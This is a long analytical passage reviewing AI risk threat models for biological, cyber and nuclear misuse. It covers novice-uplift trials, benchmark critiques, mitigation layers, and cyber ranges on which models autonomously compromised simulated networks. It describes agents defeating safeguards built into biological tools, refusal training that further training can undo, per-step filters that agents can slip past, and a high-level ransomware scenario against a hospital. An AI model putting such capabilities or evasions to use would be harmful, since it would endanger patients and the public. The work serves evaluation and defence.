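The Forum helped fund the largest experiment so far on its own central threshold. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers consulted the Forum on the design, and a Forum representative sat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the Forum had no authority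 over the trial.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, with a goal for each task but no protocol, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

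The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they devised afterwards. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (more than double). The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 9%. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

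The Forum's threshold does not specify whether the trial's figure of 1.4 times counts as "significant". A company could reasonably call it modest, as Hong and colleagues do. Another could point out that a model with millions of users needs to help only one malicious user to cause harm.

The trial covers only part of the threat model, however. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they did each task separately, so the trial did not test whether they could acquire equipment and materials or join the steps together. It also used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do.

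### Why the novices failed

The low success rates seemed to support the common assumption in biosecurity that the main bottleneck is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire through laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that text can only describe. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

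*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on a review of the participants' chats and notebooks by researchers from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and from RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which began with planning on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with access to models appeared to have passed a key part of this planning stage, yet only 12 completed the task, which suggested poor hands-on skill. But many had ordered both correct and incorrect materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore perhaps as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice what it had seemed.

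The models had often given wrong advice, and novices were unlikely to notice. Nobody can know how many of the others would have succeeded with a correct plan. The figures come only from the group with models, so they do not measure uplift, but they still change the forecast. A lack of manual skill might hold novices back for years, whereas bad planning advice disappears when the models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and respond better to poorly written questions.

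Computer-based tests already showed larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and multiple-choice questions to ten people without scientific backgrounds, and longer tasks that required programming to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. Leading experts averaged 22% on one of its eight benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices using models scored 28% on that test in a study by Scale AI's research division, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, so the novices got less than half of the available benefit.

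Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a newer but much smaller trial. Twenty participants wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work, and graders scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria. With so few participants, one good or bad plan can noticeably change a group's average. The developer used a moving baseline, comparing Beam with another company's model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone.

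### Agents and biological tools

Hong's participants had to carry out every step themselves. An AI agent could do some of the computer work, including running biological tools. These are programs trained on biological data that can predict how a biological system behaves or propose new designs. Using them has usually required expertise in both biology and computing.

RAND tested how much of that barrier remains. In June, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could manage the initial stages of working with such tools, which could make the tools accessible to people with less expertise. They called for targeted tests of whether agents can also use the tools for design. The study therefore supports the novice pathway more than the expert one, because getting a program to run does not show that an agent can design something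 new with it.

A month later, *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reported that safeguards built into the tools were ineffective against current agents. Toolmakers, which are often academic laboratories, cannot solve the problem alone.

The Forum cited both studies in its brief, published on 31 July 2026. It recommended testing agents and tools together, since each might look harmless alone. It said evaluators should check whether an agent can complete a multi-step workflow, choose suitable tools, and reconstruct abilities that a toolmaker had restricted. It also recommended monitoring an agent's actions across a whole task, because filters designed for chatbots examine single exchanges, and each step an agent takes might look like ordinary research.

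Agents make the threat model's division between novices and experts harder to apply, because an agent can supply much of the skill an attack requires. The Forum expects that some non-experts may use agents to adapt or even build specialised tools, which would let them do work on the expert pathway. It also considers systems that carry out parts of a biological workflow with little human involvement.

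The evidence on the ceiling of harm is weaker. The Forum writes that models "could" help experts with design, optimisation and complex engineering, and supports this with examples of beneficial discoveries, such as a new lead for cancer treatment that a model proposed in 2025. These examples make the concern plausible, but nobody has published a trial comparable to Hong's that tests experts.

### Three levels of mitigation

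The July 2025 taxonomy groups protections by where they operate. Model-level mitigations change the model itself. The usual example is refusal training, which trains a model to decline requests for help with biological weapons. Refusal training changes the model's behavior without removing the information it learned, so further training can undo it. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

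System-level mitigations operate outside the model. For example, a developer can run a classifier, a separate program that blocks requests and answers that appear dangerous. Its main drawback is that it can block legitimate requests, because vaccine research and weapons research share much of their vocabulary. Refusal training and automated monitoring were the only two techniques that every member's framework mentioned.

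Societal mitigations operate outside the AI company. The best known is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each sequence against a database of dangerous ones and verify who the customer is. Screening applies at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, and it works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. But it depends on the database being complete, and in 2025 the law did not require it, so some suppliers didn't screen. Supporters of a legal requirement were still collecting signatures in June 2026.

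Combining the levels helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three levels stops 80% of attempts. If their failures are independent, fewer than 1% of attempts get past all three. If they share a weakness, up to 20% could. A classifier and a refusal-trained model from the same developer may well share a weakness, but a DNA supplier's check of a customer's identity probably doesn't have the same one. This is a strong argument for measures that AI companies do not control.

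The Forum also argues for societal measures because, as training becomes cheaper, other developers will release equally capable models without safeguards, and the leading companies' protections will matter less. This is true, but it is also convenient for an industry body, since it shifts part of the work to DNA suppliers and governments. The Forum suggests that AI companies help by sharing threat intelligence and developing better screening software.

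The Forum says the choice of mitigation should depend on the threat scenario, as its two pathways show. An identity check may stop an amateur with no institution behind them, but a professional with genuine credentials would pass it. Vetting laboratory staff and controlling the most sensitive data are likely to matter more against professionals. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND favours tiered access to such data for legitimate scientists. Most biological data is openly available because openness speeds up research, so restrictions would slow discovery.

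### Are the tests too coarse?

Developers still rely heavily on benchmarks to decide which models need closer study. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) argues that these benchmarks represent the threat too crudely, mainly because a typical benchmark is a long list of unconnected questions. A model could get 75% of them wrong and still be dangerous if its correct answers together explained how to complete one important task.

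They illustrate the problem with two models that take the same 100-question test. One answers 40 correctly and the other 50, so the second looks riskier. But suppose the test has ten groups of ten questions, each measuring a different aspect of risk. The first model might get four right in every group, while the second gets all ten right in five groups and none in the five that measure potential damage and uplift. The total score doesn't show this difference, which is what a developer most needs to know.

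Ackerman and colleagues also object that benchmarks rarely distinguish between types of attacker. A state programme might want help with cutting-edge techniques, while a small extremist cell would ask basic questions much like a student's. They think low-skilled attackers are especially important because such attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and to benefit from a model. Finally, they object that benchmarks concentrate on biology, although an attacker also has to decide whether to attack, choose a target and avoid detection.

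Their alternative starts with the attack and derives the questions from it. Ten specialists helped build the structure, including people who work or have worked at the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, the US National Intelligence Council and medical and public health schools. The structure has nine broad categories of activity, which divide into 27 elements and then 117 tasks. Seven specialists and eight people without technical backgrounds wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while attempting those tasks. The researchers removed duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. A developer can add up the results at any level to see where in the process a model helps most. Forty of the 117 tasks belong to categories that are not mainly biological, such as target selection and avoiding detection.

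The framework also has limits. It is a pilot that covers only bacterial threats, not the viruses that feature in most of the studies above. The researchers acknowledge that removing questions a search engine could answer may understate the help novices get, since a model that finds the same answers much faster also helps them. As far as the researchers know, none of the specialists has ever planned a biological attack, so the framework's structure depends on past cases and reasoning. Only vetted users may see the ordered list of tasks, because it could serve as a blueprint.

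Other work supports the central complaint. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) concluded that multiple-choice questions poorly represent attackers' problems, which do not come with a list of possible answers. It noted that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of questions correctly on a well-known test of hazardous knowledge, while several studies found that models gave people no significant advantage over the internet. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, partly because existing benchmarks use tidy images chosen for scientific papers (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*).

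The Forum had anticipated parts of the objection. Its 2024 taxonomy divided the threat into steps, including acquisition and release. Its 2025 thresholds distinguished novices from experts, and in the same brief the Forum told developers to consider dangerous abilities together. In its 2026 brief, the Forum goes further. It calls for tests of whole workflows and recognises that agents could make an attack easier to carry out without contributing any new science.

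The Forum and its critics largely agree on the distinction between attackers. The Forum has done less about the non-biological parts of an attack. It mentions them, but in 2025 it chose five abilities as signs that a model may have crossed the novice threshold, and these do not include choosing a target or avoiding detection. It has offered advice on the main complaint, but no test that follows that advice. The closest published equivalent is *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents from outside the Forum, which recommends tasks that correspond to successive steps on a path to harm, with human results for comparison.

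In December 2024 the Forum said it would next map specific threat models onto its classification of tests, which would show where the tests had gaps. Ackerman and colleagues want nearly the same thing. None of the four later documents contains such a map. Under the Forum's own reporting tiers, a detailed map would go only to trusted contacts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum's members have one.

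## The cyberattack threat model

The Frontier Model Forum had much better evidence for its report on advanced cyber risks, dated 13 February 2026, than for its work on biology. Very few people have attempted a biological attack, but criminals break into computer networks every day, and security companies publish what they learn from the break-ins. Tests are also easier to run, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone.

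In other respects, cyber risk is harder to define. Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, so, as the Forum acknowledges, the abilities that help an attacker also help a defender. The field also changes quickly as engineers fix old flaws and introduce new ones, and an ability that looks advanced today may later be ordinary defensive practice. The Forum based the report on discussions among experts from its member companies and credits no outside specialists, although it had consulted them on biology.

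### Tools borrowed from computer security

The Forum recommends building on the several ways security specialists already had of describing an attack. One is the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, starting with research on the target and ending with the attacker achieving their goal. Defenders like it because blocking any one step is enough to stop the attack. An AI developer can use it to consider at which stage a model's help would matter most.

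MITRE ATT&CK is a more detailed public catalogue, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, of tactics and techniques that investigators have seen in real attacks. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as reaching more machines, and a technique is a way of achieving it. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, sorts threats into six types: posing as someone else, tampering with data, denying responsibility for an action, exposing information, making a service unavailable, and gaining more control over a system than one is allowed. Engineers usually apply STRIDE to a system they are designing, so they start from what needs protection rather than from the attacker.

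These tools mostly describe how people attack computers. An AI agent doesn't get tired and can try many routes at once, so a stage that takes a human team weeks may hardly slow it down. A catalogue of past techniques also leaves out new ones. The tools are a sensible start, but a developer that relied on them alone would probably check whether AI helps attackers only at the points where people have needed help before.

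Once analysts have an outline of the attack, they write down their assumptions about the attacker's skills, resources and aims, and about which flaws are in scope. They then look for the most severe outcomes, partly by studying past disasters. The Forum mentions the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, malware that caused billions of dollars in damage in 2017. Analysts turn these outcomes into detailed scenarios and look for the bottleneck in each. To keep the scenarios realistic, they can consult the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications, and M-Trends, a report by the security company Mandiant based on incidents it investigates.

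The Forum then suggests that developers "consider" connecting each scenario to a particular test. A firmer recommendation would have been welcome, because its biological documents don't connect scenarios to tests. The Forum's example, SWE-bench Verified, is also awkward. It tests whether a model can fix bugs in open-source software, which is only loosely related to carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all cited the benchmark in their reports. On 23 February, ten days after the date on the Forum's report, OpenAI released an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, so a developer that had tied a threat model to this score would have needed to replace it.

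The last step is to keep updating the threat model with new test results, incident reports and intelligence about attackers. The Forum wants developers to revise the assumptions as well as the scenarios, because an AI model that could not plan an attack last year may be able to now.

### Ransomware against a hospital

The Forum does not work through a complete case, but its steps are easy to apply to a ransomware attack. Ransomware is malicious software that makes an organisation's files unusable until it pays. Suppose a small criminal group wants money, can use tools made by others, and has little experience of large networks. Its target is a regional hospital. An analyst can reasonably assume that access to AI leaves the group's aims unchanged. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency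 of hostile actors but not to change their goals fundamentally.

The attack has five broad stages. The group chooses and studies the hospital, gets into its network, spreads from the first computer to more important ones, disables the systems that staff depend on, and demands payment.

Gaining access to the network is probably not the bottleneck. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes: phishing, misusing valid accounts, exploiting public-facing applications, or exploiting remote services. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* also quotes security executive Sam Thornton as saying that older operational systems can be difficult to patch. Spreading through the network is harder for this group because every network is different, and the attackers have to understand what they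 have found and change their plans when something fails. Spreading is therefore a plausible bottleneck, although an analyst might choose another stage for a hospital that had never separated its office computers from its clinical systems.

The right test depends on that choice. To measure uplift, testers could build a simulated hospital network and recruit people about as skilled as the criminals. Everyone would start from one compromised computer. Half would have the model and half only the usual tools, and testers would compare how many in each group reached the critical systems and how long they took. They could also give an AI agent the same starting point and no human help. Testers would learn very little from a quiz about ransomware, because the criminals are not held back by a lack of knowledge about the stages of an attack.

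If the model made a large difference, the developer could train it to refuse this kind of help when a user shows no sign of being authorised to test the network. The developer could also monitor whole sessions, as the Forum advises for agents that use biological tools. The hospital's own security staff need much the same help to test their defences, so the developer might give them wider access after checking who they are. The hospital could also protect itself with tested backups and a practised plan for isolating infected systems, which would work whichever model the criminals used.

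This scenario may not belong in a frontier AI framework. An attack on one hospital could kill patients, but it would almost certainly fall short of 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage. If a model helped several hundred criminal groups, their attacks together might reach that scale. The Forum leaves open how developers should weigh help to many novices against help that lets one actor carry out an enormous attack.

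Recent attacks suggest that AI help spread across many attackers is a serious concern. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, some of which interrupted services. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* explains that the attackers exploited known weaknesses with abilities that ordinary attackers already had. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. An evaluation that tested only whether a model could do something new would miss these threats.

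### Two thresholds and six wordings

The Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas. A model reaches the non-expert uplift threshold if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It reaches the autonomous attack threshold if it can conduct an attack from beginning to end without human intervention. Automation worries the companies because an automated system could attack many targets at once and keep going, while human operators can handle only a limited number and have to sleep.

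Most members also treat the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities as a warning sign. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. Attackers who rely on known flaws can do little against an organisation that installs updates promptly, but a zero-day exploit can succeed even there.

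The table condenses the wordings that the Frontier Model Forum collected, which were accurate as of January 2026. Asterisks mark Anthropic and OpenAI, which have since replaced or begun to rewrite their frameworks.

| Member | What the model could do | Attacker's skill, or degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give material uplift, beyond other public research and tools, in discovering new high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding |
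| Anthropic* | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploits, complex malware or extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Skill not specified. Either help or automation is enough |
| Google | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified |
| Meta | Compromise a corporate-scale network that follows best practice; find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; or cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams | The first two are automated. Not specified for fraud |
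| Microsoft | *High:* give meaningful uplift with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. *Critical:* give meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enable new strategies against hardened targets | *High:* low to medium skill. *Critical:* low skill for vulnerabilities, well-resourced experts for new strategies |
| OpenAI* | *High:* remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. *Critical:* develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets | *High:* automated. *Critical:* no human intervention for exploits, and only a high-level goal for whole attacks |

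"Hardened" means that the target's owners have taken extra steps to protect it. Microsoft also has Low and Medium levels, which cover gathering public information and helping with simple phishing.

The consensus is looser than the Forum's summary suggests. Amazon describes a moderately skilled attacker, not quite a novice, and Google does not specify who receives the uplift. Only Meta and OpenAI clearly describe a model carrying out a whole attack by itself. The Forum's table includes only thresholds on which the Forum saw consensus, so a company's full framework may contain more, but these differences appear even in the passages the Forum selected to show agreement.

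These differences could lead the four companies to different decisions about the same result. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a well-protected company network by combining known techniques in a routine way. Under Meta's wording, the agent has produced the first of the three outcomes. Under OpenAI's, it has probably reached High, but not Critical, which requires a new strategy. Amazon would need to know whether the model could help a moderately skilled person find new vulnerabilities, and Microsoft would need to know whether it would help someone with little skill.

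### Capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, an AI agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Human hackers have long used the same format for training and competitions. The agent works in an isolated environment and success is easy to score, so testers can give it hundreds of attempts at different levels of difficulty.

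Scores have risen fast. OpenAI reported 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

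A high score shows that a model has particular skills, but not that it could use them together in a real attack. The Forum lists several reasons for caution. The agent is told to find a flag, while a real attacker may not know what is worth looking for. The model's training data may also have included solutions to public exercises. Developers give their agents different tools and instructions, so scores from different companies are hard to compare.

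A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where an agent has to plan, gather information and recover from mistakes over a long operation. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building its own ranges because public CTFs were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. The network has four sections and, by AISI's count, about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

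A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment that no model had finished before. In April, the earlier version got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

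Ten attempts are too few for an exact comparison. The difference between three completions and six could easily be chance, and AISI had earlier reported 2 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 (in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The direction of change is much clearer than the exact completion rates. Models were also still improving when they reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process in one attempt, so a determined attacker with a larger budget might do better.

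Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation, and open-weight models were about seven months behind the leaders on the ranges. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that AISI considers this seven-month estimate weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks, because AISI has so few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model that fails on a range lacks hacking skills or loses track of a long plan.

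### What happens when nobody is defending the network

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model can attack without hiding its activity. In a real hospital, the same behaviour might alert someone who then disconnects the first infected computer before the attack spreads.

A range without defenders can show that a model can get from one end of a vulnerable network to the other, but not whether it would remain unnoticed or adapt after being discovered. Speed could help the model, since a defender who takes a day to investigate an alarm is little use against an attack that takes five hours, but a test without defenders can't show whether the model would finish before anyone responded. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not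 say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. In The Last Ones, the designers had arranged vulnerabilities into a sequence for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they planted no such route in Zero Energy because they wanted to test whether a model could find one on its own.

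In results published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already classified as Critical, solved it in all 11 runs that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

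These alarming numbers come from a test with flaws that favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one important set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they began further inside the network than AISI had planned, though still without login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI intends to correct this mistake and test starting positions inside and outside the network.

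AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). More computing time, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the models' performance. The results probably understate how well the models could do on this network, but they probably also overstate how easily the models could do the same against a network with an alert security team.

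Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly warned that the results were not proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance for a hospital with old equipment and nobody monitoring its network at night.

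### Five indicators and no deciding test

The Forum names five abilities that may indicate that a model has reached one of the two core thresholds:

- helping to plan an attack, for example by collecting information about a target
- discovering a new zero-day exploit, or helping someone to do so
- developing complex malware, or helping someone to do so
- gaining further privileges inside a system and moving through it, or helping someone to do so
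- carrying out an entire attack on a hardened target without human help

For each ability, testers ask whether the model performs significantly better than other available resources. Some abilities are much stronger evidence than others. Microsoft places gathering public information about security threats at its Low level, whereas carrying out an entire attack autonomously would nearly amount to crossing the autonomous threshold. The fourth ability matters most in the hospital example. The list doesn't include deceiving staff or hiding from defenders as separate abilities, though the Forum mentions both among the skills that testers measure.

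As it does for biology, the Forum advises relying on several kinds of evidence together, and evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show why. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, examined the model in September 2026. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities. But the model scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's results less than three months later, the same model defeated a hardened network in every completed run.

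Both findings can be correct, because the two organisations used different targets and had no common standard for what "hardened" means. If a threshold mentions hardened targets, someone who saw only Irregular's result might conclude that the model fell short of it, while AISI's result alone might suggest that the model had crossed it. Irregular also scored evasion, which Zero Energy barely tested because it had no security team.

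Neither result measures how much the model helps a person. The Forum's appendix lists more than 40 public cyber evaluations, but only two include an uplift study, and both date from 2024 and involve Meta's models. The members have agreed on a threshold for helping non-experts but have published almost nothing that measures such help directly.

The missing trials matter less as models become more independent. If a model can complete a whole attack from a single instruction, a novice who gets past the safeguards can do nearly as much as an expert. For less capable models, the missing trials are a serious problem. An agent that gets stuck at step 22 of 32 has failed the range, but a person with moderate skill might be able to help it past that step, and neither the agent's score nor the person's ability would show what the two could do together.

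Tests also become too easy as models improve. By May 2026 the leading models had success rates near 100% on the longest of AISI's short tasks, even under a strict limit on text, so AISI could no longer measure their abilities precisely. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models did substantially better than even that trend predicted. If a developer bases a threshold on a test score, the test may no longer be informative by the time the next model is ready.

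### Safeguards when defenders want the same help

Requests about biological weapons are often suspicious because few people have a good reason to make them, whereas thousands of security professionals look for software flaws as part of their ordinary work. The Forum therefore recommends that automated filters consider more than the words of a request, including who is asking, what kind of target is involved, and whether the help addresses a bottleneck. If a developer's threat model identifies spreading through a network as the step that stops most criminals, the developer can treat requests for help with that step more strictly than general questions about security.

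Developers can also train a model to respond safely to ambiguous questions without refusing them outright, for example by explaining how a type of attack works and how to prevent it. They can also use probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can flag a dangerous answer before the model completes it. Probes take little compute to run, but developers usually have to retrain them for each new version of a model.

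The most distinctive protection in this field is trusted access, in which a developer gives its strongest cyber abilities first, or only, to people who have shown that they work on defence. This could give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Deciding whom to trust is difficult because credentials can be false, people change jobs, and manual checks are slow. Small organisations may also lack the staff to pass a demanding vetting process, so the regional hospital in the example might be among the last to benefit.

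The head start that trusted access gives defenders is also temporary. AISI's range results suggest that open-weight models match the leaders' performance after roughly seven months. Attackers could then download comparable abilities without facing the leading companies' safeguards. The value of trusted access therefore depends on how much defenders repair before then. This is a good reason to release strong models to defenders early, but it doesn't mean that the danger has passed.

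### Undefined words and missing attackers

The Forum admits several weaknesses in the thresholds. One is that, as in biology, its members have no agreed measure of "significant" uplift. In cyberattacks, uplift could mean a higher success rate, less time, lower cost or more targets, and a model might make a large difference to one and none to the others. A successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so cost may turn out to be the most important of the four, but none of the wordings in the table mentions it explicitly.

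The members have no shared definition of "state of the art" security or "best practice" either, although several thresholds depend on such terms. Zero Energy, for example, had strong identity controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators, which is more than many companies have, but it lacked recent updates and a security team. Meta gives "fully patched" as an example of best practice, so it could argue that a model that defeated Zero Energy had not yet produced the outcome in its framework. A critic could reply that hardly any real company would count as protected under such a strict reading. The Forum suggests that members may need to agree on a definition, but does not offer one.

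The report also says little about highly skilled attackers with government support, often called advanced persistent threats. Most of the thresholds concern people with little skill, and Microsoft's Critical level is the only one in the table that explicitly mentions well-resourced experts. The Forum suggests that government-backed groups might be a lower priority because they are already capable, so they may gain less immediate value from a model, and because they may pay more attention to international norms.

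The first reason is stronger than the second. An expert team has less to learn, but it can employ only so many experts, and a model that does the work of a junior specialist could let the team attack many more targets. As for norms, Anthropic had already reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used its model before the Forum published the report. ITPro reports that the NCSC now expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. The Forum concedes that these actors may be the most capable of causing the greatest harm.

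## The nuclear security workshops

AI developers can find plenty of published research on computer break-ins and a fair amount on pathogens, but much less on nuclear threats, because governments classify much of the relevant information. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation, worked on this problem by introducing AI developers to specialists in protecting nuclear material and facilities. The two groups had previously had little contact.

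*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) presents the results to the nuclear profession. Sarah Case Lackner is a former nuclear security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Zaheed Kara has worked on AI risk in industry. The Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops, but the paper's findings are Case Lackner and Kara's own. The Forum's *Research Update*, published on 30 January 2026, addresses AI developers. The Forum refers to "virtual and in-person workshops", while the VCDNP lists two virtual meetings, in July and October 2025, and a series of consultations with experts. The exercise was small by either account, and the Forum calls its findings preliminary.

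### Working around classified knowledge

Few people at an AI company are allowed to know how someone might build a nuclear weapon and where they would probably fail, which is an obvious starting point for a threat model. They can't write a good test without knowing which replies from a model would be dangerous, and the officials who do know can't tell them. Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its public report on that model's tests. The company said it had a limited understanding of the actors and abilities behind its highest CBRN threshold, partly because of restrictions on access to information.

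The workshops avoided the problem by studying an earlier stage, the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. A group without government backing probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon, but Case Lackner and Kara accept that it might build a crude one using public information. They therefore treat access to nuclear material as the main obstacle. Participants could discuss how facilities protect that material without discussing weapons.

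This was a sensible choice because the general principles of nuclear security appear in published international guidance, so AI developers and experts from different countries could discuss them without security clearances. Protecting nuclear material also works however much an attacker knows about weapons, since even a perfect design is useless without the material to build it.

The workshops did not examine whether a model could help someone design a weapon. Thieves who obtained material would still have to turn it into a device, and neither document estimates how much a model would help them do that. Obtaining material is also not a bottleneck for a government that can produce its own. Anthropic's highest CBRN threshold concerns help to "moderately-resourced state programs", so a developer with a threshold like that would need a different threat model.

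To keep the project manageable, the organisers also left out radioactive material that can't be used in a nuclear device, although it falls within the "R" in CBRN, and the weaknesses of AI systems that nuclear facilities install themselves. The second omission will matter more if operators adopt AI for maintenance, a use the Forum mentions as a benefit.

### Two outcomes and three abilities

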